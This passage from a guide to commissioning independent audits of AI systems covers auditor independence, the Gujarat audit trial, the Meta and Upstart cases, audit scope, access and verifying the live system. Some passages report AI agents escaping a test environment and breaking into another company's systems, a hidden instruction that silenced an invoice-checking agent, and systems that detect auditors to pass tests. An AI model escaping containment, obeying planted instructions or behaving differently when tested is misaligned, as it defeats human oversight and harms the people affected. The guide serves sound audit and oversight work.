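In other respects the final law is stricter. CalMatters' text of the law bans auditors from reviewing their own work, while the committee's summary of the draft lists a ban on financial interests but not on self-review. The law also requires the auditor to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each fault. An auditor may therefore recommend a new threshold, but one that designs and installs it probably can't audit it the following year, so a careful buyer would have someone else build the fix.

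Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's standards. The state still registers them, but it refers complaints it upholds to the accountancy board. A buyer choosing between an accounting firm and a specialist firm is therefore comparing auditors who follow different rules.

AB 1405 protects an audit firm's employees if they report the firm's misconduct. An industry coalition that included TechNet told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that this protection duplicated existing law. The protection does not help an auditor whose client threatens to sue. Of the seven tests, only the EU's directly forbids the auditee from putting undue pressure on the auditor.

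Auditors can better resist pressure if they control the final text of their reports. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biosecurity risks and helped to write AEF-1, lets developers see its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but developers have no authority to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and it states which in every public report. This disclosure lets readers judge the financial tie for themselves, but it does not remove the dependence.

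### Auditors that share the auditee's model

These tests concern people, organisations and money. An auditor could pass all of them and still share the auditee's blind spots, because auditors now use AI in their own work and may choose the same model as the auditee.

Suppose an employer's screening system uses a commercial language model to read CVs and write a reason for each rejection. The auditor has 6,000 rejections to review, so she asks the same model whether each reason is fair. If the model treats a career gap as a sign of low commitment when it screens CVs, it will probably accept that reason when it reviews the rejections. Language models also tend to favour text that resembles their own output.

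Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for the effect. Let pA be the probability that the auditee misses a fault and pB the probability that the auditor misses it. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and rises towards 1 as they coincide. Then:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

The term before the plus sign is the probability that both sides would miss the fault by coincidence. The term after it is the extra risk from shared blind spots. If each side misses 10% of faults and the misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, shared blind spots add 4.5 percentage points, so 5.5% get past both.

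Out of 1,000 faults, the auditee would miss 100. An auditor whose misses were unrelated to the auditee's would catch 90 of those, but one whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the auditee's would catch only 45. Both auditors would miss 10% of all faults, so a buyer who compared only the overall accuracy of their tools would see no difference.

Hiring more auditors that use the same model adds little. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that *n* auditors are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between each pair. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of auditors is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

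Choosing a different vendor's model adds less independence than one might expect. In earlier research that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were rating generated text, so the figure may not hold for audits. The problem predates language models. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

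Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled an audit of an AI agent that checks invoices. One fault was a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that stopped the agent from raising an alarm. An outside firm whose AI belonged to the same model family as the agent found and reported 8.9% of the cases the agent had missed. An internal team with unrelated technology and tamper-resistant records found and reported 51.6%, even though internal teams were assumed to report only 60% of what they find, compared with 90% for an outside firm.

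These figures come from the researchers' assumptions, not from real audits. One assumption is that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the auditee's. The ranking does not depend on that exact value, though. With the other assumptions unchanged, the outside firm would do better only if that share fell below about 40%.

One group of researchers proposes grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, which technical components it shares with the auditee, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the grade for the whole audit. An audit by a regulator's appointee would score 0 if the appointee ran the auditee's model on the auditee's own account of events. Using the lowest grade assumes that a 2 on one scale is comparable with a 2 on another, and the researchers acknowledge that they have to design the scales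 to make this true. The scheme is most useful as a warning that a strong mandate doesn't make up for sharing a model with the auditee.

Many bias audits can avoid the problem because comparing selection rates doesn't require AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander themselves consider a conventional audit sufficient for a system that scores applications but leaves the decision to a human. Where an auditor does need AI, it can use a different vendor's model and have a person or a fixed rule repeat the most important checks. If the vendor won't reveal which model its system uses, the buyer should assume that the auditor uses the same one.

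### Questions to ask an auditor

A buyer should get written answers to these questions, signed by the lead auditor, before agreeing to the audit:

1. Do the firm, its owners or anyone on the team hold shares in the developer or the deployer? Does any part of the fee depend on the result?
2. What share of the firm's income last year came from the developer, the deployer and their affiliates? If it was above 10%, how does the firm protect its judgement?
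3. Has the firm designed, configured or advised on this system, or built any repair that it will now assess?
4. Who on the team has worked for either organisation in the past 12 months, and who is discussing a job there? How many years running has the firm audited this client?
5. Who can cut off the auditor's access, delay the report or change its wording?
6. Which AI models will the auditor use, and for which checks? Does the system under test use any of the same ones?
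7. Which unfavourable findings has the firm published, and did those clients hire it again?

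## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit firm that publishes a harsh report may lose the client. Suppose a lender pays a firm $40,000 a year and would normally keep it for five more years. If reporting bias gives the lender an even chance of going elsewhere, the firm loses $100,000 in expected fees. If softening the finding carries a 2% chance of being noticed, and the firm would then lose $1 million of other business, the expected loss is only $20,000. The firm therefore has a financial reason to soften the finding. A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result, like the one in California's SB 813, doesn't remove this incentive, because it comes from the fees for future audits.

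Many auditors would still report the bias, but a lender that can choose its auditor can look for one that won't, and lenient firms will win business from strict ones. A reputation for accuracy may also attract clients who need outsiders to believe the report. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone which pressure is stronger, but economists have tested the question in a market for pollution audits.

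### The Gujarat trial

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had had to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. This happened even though audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

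The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the audit system for those plants in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
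4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

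The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. But 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks, so some false reporting remained. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, which let the researchers compare each firm with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new system. The same firms reported more honestly at plants that could not dismiss them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

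Plants under the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audit visits. Water pollution accounted for nearly all of the drop, and the fall in air pollution could easily have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. An honest report put these plants at the most risk, because the regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

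A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, which made the average difference look larger. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much pollution fell. Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

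### Which parts of the package mattered

Every plant under the new system got all the changes together, so the trial can't show what random assignment, central payment or back-checks would each have achieved alone. There is some weaker evidence about accuracy pay. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but not under the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

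Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at one plant became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that somebody might check there too. The trial provides no separate evidence on the effects of random assignment or central payment.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when somebody checks their work. And an auditor assigned at random can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it. This reasoning seems right, so an organisation that copies only the flat fee cannot expect an 80% fall in false reporting.

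### How far the result applies to AI

The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The incentives in AI auditing look much the same, but the measurements are different. Gujarat's law set emission limits in milligrams, and a second team could check a reading by sampling the same chimney. Selection rates can also be checked, since a second auditor who counts the same applicants should get the same number. Year-old hiring records are also easier to re-examine than last month's emissions.

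Other AI faults are harder to check. Two honest auditors could reach different verdicts on the Epic sepsis model because they define sepsis differently, and a bonus for accuracy would then reward whichever one agreed with the back-checker. Red-teaming is even harder to check, because if a second red team finds a fault that the first one missed, the first team may have been dishonest, careless or unlucky.

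Duflo and colleagues mention one possible answer, a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. Someone commissioning a red team could plant a few known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the team finds. They would use a copy because a fault planted in the live system could keep a real applicant from getting a job.

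An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a system works. For audits that require this, the researchers suggest assigning the auditor for more than a year, although this increases the risk that the auditor becomes too familiar with those it audits. The regulator also sometimes cut off the polluting plants' electricity. An AI deployer that expects no penalty has less reason to fix what an honest auditor finds.

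Whatever the fault, anyone checking an auditor's work needs independent data. The Gujarat colleges took their own samples. Recalculating averages from the auditors' worksheets would have confirmed the arithmetic but missed the invented readings. The reviewer of Meta's advertising system was in a similar position.

### Meta and Guidehouse

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for housing discrimination, alleging that its advertising tools and the algorithms that decide who sees each ad discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also agreed to build a system to make the audience for each housing ad more like the people eligible to see it.

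The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required an independent reviewer to check the results every four months. Meta proposed the reviewer and paid its reasonable fees, but the government had to consent, and a court would choose if the two sides could not agree. The reviewer could not be anyone whom either side had already paid or consulted in the matter, and the parties had to disclose any other work the candidate had done for them in the past five years. They chose Guidehouse, a consultancy.

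If Meta and the reviewer disagreed about access to information, they had ten business days to resolve the dispute. The government and Meta then had another twenty before the matter went to court. If Meta marked material as confidential, the reviewer could show it only to the government.

The government and Meta also agreed what the reviewer would measure. An impression is one display of an ad. For each housing ad, Meta compared each group's share of impressions with a baseline, which was that group's share of all the ads recently shown to the eligible audience. The difference, called the variance, is:

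Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |baseline share − actual share|

If men and women each have a baseline share of 50%, but women receive 60% of an ad's impressions and men 40%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance at 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of ads and for race in 81.0%. It estimated race from surname and address.

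Meta met the targets. According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), 95.1% of these ads were within the limit for sex and 85.5% for race from May to August 2024. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got the same percentages. Since it had no data on individual users, it tested parts of Meta's method on an artificial dataset with 10 million combinations of surname and area.

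Guidehouse found some imperfections, including audience samples that were smaller than planned and impressions that dropped out of the calculation. When it assumed the worst about the affected ads, Meta still met every target, and the closest result was 83.0% against a required 80.1%. These checks could catch a wrong formula or a poor sampling method, but were much less likely to catch wrong totals. There is no sign that Meta supplied wrong totals.

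*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit by academics who had no privileged access and bought ads as ordinary customers. They ran 36 pairs of ads, spending $20 on each ad over 24 hours. The ads in each pair were identical, except that the researchers labelled one as a housing ad, which switched on Meta's correction. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads.

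In all eighteen pairs that tested for race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads, which may make the correction look better than it is. Still, ads for golf and for a hair product reached similar audiences, which would be surprising if the correction did nothing.

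The experiment also revealed a drawback that the official reviewer lacked the data to detect. The corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared saw the ad less. Meta had made delivery more equal partly by showing the ad to fewer people, rather than by giving the underserved group more chances to see it.

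Imana and colleagues trace part of the problem to the agreed measure, which counts impressions rather than the number of people who see an ad. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would get a perfect score of zero. The measure also gives equal weight to every ad above the minimum size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the race target while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the researchers do not show that it did.

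Meta had also voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit ads, where no legal target applied. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, the variance stayed above 10%. This test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the legal target made a difference.

The court could enforce the settlement, and two consecutive failures would have triggered a formal dispute process. The settlement was to last until 27 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer. By then Meta had changed how it delivered housing ads, but the reports did not establish whether more people were seeing the ads.

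### Upstart and the less discriminatory model

Upstart is an online lender whose AI models help decide who gets a loan and at what price. The models use unconventional data, including borrowers' education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, were concerned that this could disadvantage people of colour. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) records that the groups and Upstart responded by agreeing to appoint an independent monitor. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, took the role and worked with two other firms, Sentrana and BLDS. It is unclear who paid them.

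The monitor tested whether any of the model's inputs acted as a close stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race, and whether the model approved or priced loans differently for different groups. It found no close stand-ins, though the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) cautioned that such tests can't rule out inputs that act as a stand-in only in combination. The monitor found no differences in pricing but did find lower approval rates for Black applicants.

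Under US fair-lending law, a lender whose model disadvantages a protected group must adopt a less discriminatory alternative if one would reasonably meet its legitimate business needs. In its third report, in September 2022, the monitor identified an alternative model that would probably have qualified. But Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, as Relman Colfax explains, so the monitor instead recommended that the company apply the same methods to its current model and later updates.

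The two sides then disagreed about how well an alternative has to perform. Relman Colfax wanted the comparison to account for the uncertainty in every forecast of a model's performance. Suppose a lender expects 5.0% of its borrowers to default, though the true figure could be anywhere from 4.6% to 5.4%. An alternative model would approve more Black applicants, with an expected default rate of 5.1%. A monitor could reasonably call the two models comparable because 5.1% is well within that range. The lender could reply that the extra 0.1 percentage points would still add an expected loss of about $1 million on $1 billion of loans, if it recovers nothing from defaulters.

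Both points are sound. The dispute is about how much expected profit the law requires a lender to give up, which can't be determined from statistics. But if lenders could reject an alternative over any measurable loss of accuracy, they would rarely have to adopt one, and the word "reasonably" would mean very little.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations and improved its fair-lending programme, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). It refused the alternative model, arguing that the loss of accuracy would be unacceptable. It proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the gap in approval rates, but acknowledged that the monitor had not validated this claim. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to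 National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. Relman Colfax (2024) still believed that its alternative model would probably have been viable. The monitor could examine more than Meta's reviewer could, because it could check whether a fairer model existed as well as whether the company had met an agreed number. But it could only evaluate and recommend, so Upstart could refuse its most important recommendation.

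### Ways to appoint and pay

Capture happens when an organisation gains influence over whoever is supposed to scrutinise it. No way of appointing and paying auditors removes this risk, and the safer ways usually cost more or take longer to set up.

| Design | Cost | Delay | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee chooses, with safeguards such as fixed fees and limits on ties | Lowest, but competition can push fees below the cost of proper work | Short | High, because the auditee controls the next contract |
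| The auditee proposes and a regulator approves | The audit fee, plus the regulator's time | Weeks or months, longer if a court has to decide | Moderate. The regulator can reject a bad candidate, but the auditee still nominates and pays |
| A regulator assigns an auditor from a pool | High enough fees for proper work, plus certification and back-checks | Long to set up, and each new auditor must learn the system | Low at first, though auditors could take side payments or collude with back-checkers |
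| A levy on developers or deployers funds the audits | Shared across the industry, including organisations that nobody audits that year | Long, since it usually needs legislation | Lower for each audit, but the industry may lobby to cut the levy |
| A public body does the testing | Permanent staff and equipment | Long to set up, then possible queues | Little pressure from clients, but governments control the budget and staff may want industry jobs |

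A levy changes who pays the auditor, but if a lender could still pick its own, audit firms would still compete to please the lender. A levy therefore works best with a pool that assigns auditors. The Gujarat trial did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. Companies that had to pay for the pool might have resisted it or demanded a say in how it was run.

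A pool also needs enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the trial's first year and 34 in the second. More firms wanted to join the new system than were needed, probably because it paid almost twice the usual price. Few places have that many qualified AI auditors. If a pool had only three firms, random assignment would soon send them back to the same clients.

A public body avoids that shortage only if it can hire the experts itself. It also has a conflict of interest when it tests a system used by a police force or benefits agency, because the same government funds the body and runs the system. For those systems, a legislature or court, rather than a minister, should probably control the body's budget and appointments.

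For systems that affect jobs, loans or medical care, the best long-term arrangement is probably to pay auditors from a pool funded by a levy and have a separate team back-check their work. This is closest to the package that worked in Gujarat. Regulator approval is a reasonable interim step, provided the reviewer can collect its own data and help decide what to measure.

An employer that needs an audit this year can't create a levy, but it can give up some control over the auditor. It could shortlist three qualified firms and let a trade union or another body that its managers don't control choose one. It could put the whole fee in escrow (money held by a neutral party) before work starts, and commit to the firm for three years with no right to dismiss it over its findings. It could also pay a second firm to repeat a random fifth of the measurements from the raw records, which might add about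 $8,000 to a $40,000 audit. The Gujarat trial did not test this cheaper version, but each step makes it less risky for the auditor to be honest or more risky to be lenient.

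## Commissioning the work: scope, access and proof that the live system was tested

An employer that has chosen an auditor and put the fee in escrow still has to define what the auditor will test, and the wording can change the result. In the invented hiring case, 1,800 of 6,000 men and 960 of 4,000 women reached a recruiter, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80. Suppose an automatic filter first rejected 200 men and 500 women for long career gaps, and the system scored only the remaining applicants. If the contract defines the population as "applicants whom the system scored", the audit leaves out those 700 people. The same number of men and women still reach a recruiter, but the men's rate becomes 31.0%, the women's 27.4%, and the impact ratio rises to 0.88.

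### Writing the scope

It helps to define the audit's scope by the decision instead of the software. An audit of which applicants a recruiter reads covers the filter, the score, the threshold and any recruiter who overrules them, rather than only bias in the ranking model. The contract should then name the population (everyone who applied, including those who later withdrew), the period, and each version of the tool that ran during it. If the vendor updated the tool in June, the year's records come from two systems, and combining them could hide unfair results from the second.

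The audit should also cover the human reviewers. The auditor needs to know how often recruiters overrule the score, how long they spend on each case, and whether they advance low-scoring men more often than low-scoring women. Recruiters may fear that managers will use these figures to discipline them, so the employer can replace their names with codes before it hands over the records.

Readers can easily misunderstand a sound audit with a narrow scope. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports on an audit of pymetrics, whose software screens job candidates. Pymetrics said it checked each model before release against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and retrained any model that failed. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the auditors mainly examined whether the company's source code carried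 out this procedure as documented. That is useful for a buyer to know, but an employer could still set a threshold at which the same model selects far fewer women, and a check of the vendor's code would not reveal it.

The parties should also agree on the standard before anyone sees results. The invented employer's impact ratio is exactly 0.80, so it passes the four-fifths rule. But its gap of six percentage points is statistically significant, because a gap that large among 10,000 applicants would almost never arise by chance. An employer that has already seen the numbers will be tempted to choose the rule it passes. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, the scientific practice of recording questions, measures and criteria for success before obtaining any results.

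Questions agreed in advance can also restrict an auditor too much. In 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

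Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge. This is compatible with pre-registration if the contract fixes the main comparisons and reserves part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for testing problems the auditor finds along the way. The report should label those later tests as exploratory.

### Budget, publication and early termination

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit of an advanced AI developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. An audit of one hiring tool covers far less and should cost a fraction of that. The employer should also name the staff who will answer the auditor's questions. Otherwise, the auditor could lose three weeks of a fixed-fee job waiting for someone to explain the column headings in a database.

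Publication rights cause more argument. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Yet two people familiar with the talks said both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reviews and signs off reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details, does not want to approve whole reports, and lets evaluators say when the cuts were large.

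A sign-off rule for newcomers applies to the firms least able to resist pressure. The rule OpenAI described is better because readers at least learn that something is missing. But as one of Reuters' sources pointed out, an outsider may need the information a company considers secret to judge the risk.

Confidentiality is less of a problem for bias audits, because a selection rate reveals almost nothing about how the software works. The contract can list results that nobody may treat as confidential, such as selection rates, error rates and the existence of a fault.

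Confidentiality clauses should not prevent the auditor from going to a regulator. Meta's settlement over housing ads let the reviewer show confidential material to the government and nobody else, and a private contract could copy that arrangement.

An auditee that can't change a report may still cancel the audit before the auditor writes it. The contract should limit termination to listed causes, such as a data breach by the auditor. If the audit ends early, the contract should also let the auditor publish the findings so far and explain why the work stopped.

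### What each level of access reveals

Researchers call an audit "black-box" if the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs, and "white-box" if the auditor can also examine the model's inner workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including documents, training data and internal test results. Bias auditors should consider logs of real decisions separately, because these logs record what happened to actual people.

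| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit invented cases and compare the results | What happened to real people, and how staff used the output |
| Logs of real decisions | Calculate selection and error rates, and find when they changed | Cases that nobody logged, and the reasons for a difference |
| Documents | Learn what the system predicts, which data trained it and what earlier tests found | Whether practice matches the documents |
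| Model internals | Search efficiently for failures and trace their causes | How thresholds and reviewers turn an output into a decision |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because queries give concrete evidence about it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains why an auditor may need more. A finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none. An auditor with access to the system's internals can calculate which small change to an input would shift the output most, while an auditor limited to queries has to search for it by trial and error. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires open-ended queries and treats access to internals as the ideal. It also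 requires that auditors have enough computing power and time to revise their tests.

Documents are easy to undervalue. The researchers who found the bias in the care-management algorithm knew that it predicted cost, not illness. They could have learned this from a single line of documentation, while a thousand queries might have given them only hints.

### How much access, data and computing an audit needs

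Goyal and colleagues used simulation to measure the value of different resources to auditors. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each one's depth of access to the model, its number of queries or transcripts, and the size of its own network, which was a proxy for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

The simulated auditors first had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in a model's average prediction. The researchers built 1,650 small models with differing gaps and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. A larger auditing network cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where a gap of 1 would mean that the model favoured everyone in one group and nobody in the other. With moderately large networks, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing more of the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03,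 which makes sense because the gap is calculated from outputs the auditor can already see.

Access mattered much more when the developer was cheating. In this task, which used 1,500 small models, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision and still look plausible. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, even with 1,400 queries per model. Seeing the raw score behind each decision raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Seeing the neural network layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. With all of this access, the average AUC was still about 0.69, so even full access did not guarantee detection.

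The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no view of the internal layers, the simulated auditors reached an AUC of 0.90. With one layer visible, they reached 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. For kinds of lie that the auditors had not trained on, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

The exact numbers probably won't carry over to a real hiring tool. The models in the first two tasks were tiny and had only five inputs, and the auditing networks learned from more than a thousand models whose true answers the researchers knew. Goyal and colleagues' charts also show the best of the 64 runs. The simulations left out logs, which are probably what an employer's auditor needs most, and counting selections from a year of logs takes hardly any computing power.

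The broad pattern is still useful in a negotiation. Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between resources, meaning that an auditor can sometimes make up for less of one with more of another. If a vendor refuses to show its model's internals, the employer can ask for more records and more queries instead, and will lose little if the work is a bias audit. The employer should insist on raw scores as well as decisions, because vendors can supply them easily and the simulated auditors couldn't detect cheating at all without them.

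### The auditee's objections

Vendors and employers usually resist access on grounds of privacy, trade secrecy or security, any of which can be a genuine concern or an excuse.

Privacy is the employer's strongest objection, since CVs contain addresses, health details and employment histories. The auditor can work on the employer's own servers and take away only totals. Removing names also protects applicants, but an auditor may need surnames to estimate ethnicity where nobody recorded it. A separate team can add the estimates and then delete the names.

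Trade secrets are mostly the vendor's concern. Cen and Alur observe that the more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Even query access carries some risk, because a rival who could send enough queries might train a copy on the answers.

Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk without refusing access. An auditor can develop tests on a mock version of the model and data, then send them to the developer's servers to run on the real model and data. The auditor can also work on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Non-disclosure agreements add a legal penalty for leaks. The researchers note that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak know-how, because competitors keep trying to recruit them.

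Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI audits use "clean teams", as companies negotiating a merger already do. Members of these teams see confidential information but stay out of decisions in which it would create a conflict.

Anthropic, OpenAI and outside evaluators have discussed measures that include having company staff watch the evaluators work, Reuters reports. However, staff who watch an auditor also learn the tests, and could adjust the system to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the auditee can neither observe nor influence the tests. Supervision is compatible with this if the vendor's staff inspect only what the auditor takes out of the room, or if a neutral third party watches instead.

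Outside testers sometimes cause security problems. OpenAI disclosed that one of its testing partners, Irregular, had misconfigured an environment meant to be isolated, which let models reach the public internet. In an audit of a hiring tool, a more likely accident is the loss of a laptop containing applicants' CVs. The contract can require encryption, a deletion date and prompt notice of any breach.

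If a company still refuses, the auditor should cover the subject in the report anyway. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, as established auditing standards provide. In a bias audit, this could mean reporting that the vendor's claim of equal error rates is unproven because the vendor withheld the scores.

### Testers whom nobody invited

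A contract protects only the auditor who signs it. An academic or journalist who tests a hiring system without permission may have to create fictitious applicants, which many websites forbid. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

In the US, testers who use fake accounts now face less risk of prosecution. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later worked on the pymetrics audit, went to court over their plan to use such accounts to test job sites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking the sites' terms of service as they planned would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough on its own to justify charges under that act. But a company can still close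 a tester's account or sue for breach of contract.

A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's own terms, that testers who follow certain rules will not face such consequences. Brundage and colleagues favour targeted safe harbours for good-faith work that follows established best practice. An employer's version could cover anyone who uses only invented applicants, stops if they encounter a real person's data, keeps the number of applications small, and reports a fault privately 90 days before publishing it. The vendor has to make the same promise, because the employer cannot waive the vendor's rights.

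A data thief who copies real CVs has already broken the conditions, which largely answers the objection companies may raise that thieves would call themselves researchers. A harder problem is that a voluntary promise covers only the companies willing to make it, so legislation has to protect researchers from the rest.

### Proving that the audited system is the one in use

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions on the road. An AI vendor could do something similar if it recognised the auditor's account or noticed a burst of nearly identical CVs. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change a model's output on the tested cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Query results match the system's behaviour in practice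 only if the system treats auditors and customers alike, although Cen and Alur write that the match is guaranteed.

Accidental mismatches between the tested system and the live one are probably more common than deliberate ones. A vendor might give the auditor a demonstration account that runs the newest version while the employer's account runs a version three months older.

The auditor should begin with version records. The vendor's release log shows which model it supplied on each date, and the employer's settings history shows which thresholds applied. The vendor can also supply a hash of each model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing the two organisations' logs may reveal a false entry in either one.

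The auditor can then replay logged decisions by submitting a random sample of past applications to the system under test and comparing the new scores with those in the log. If a different version made 2% of the year's decisions, and its scores for those applicants differed from those of the system under test, the probability that a sample of 200 would include none of them is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so she would almost certainly notice. Replaying works only if the log is complete, which she can check against rejection emails or recruiters' calendars.

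Unannounced repeat tests address the risk that a vendor could recognise the auditor and treat its test differently. Weeks after the official test, someone submits the same invented applications through an ordinary account and compares the results. These submissions need the same safeguards as any other test on a live system.

Exact comparison fails when a system uses a language model that may answer the same question differently each time. The auditor then has to compare whole patterns of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for checking whether companies that offered Meta's Llama models were running them as Meta released them. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the service, and calculates:

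Difference = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

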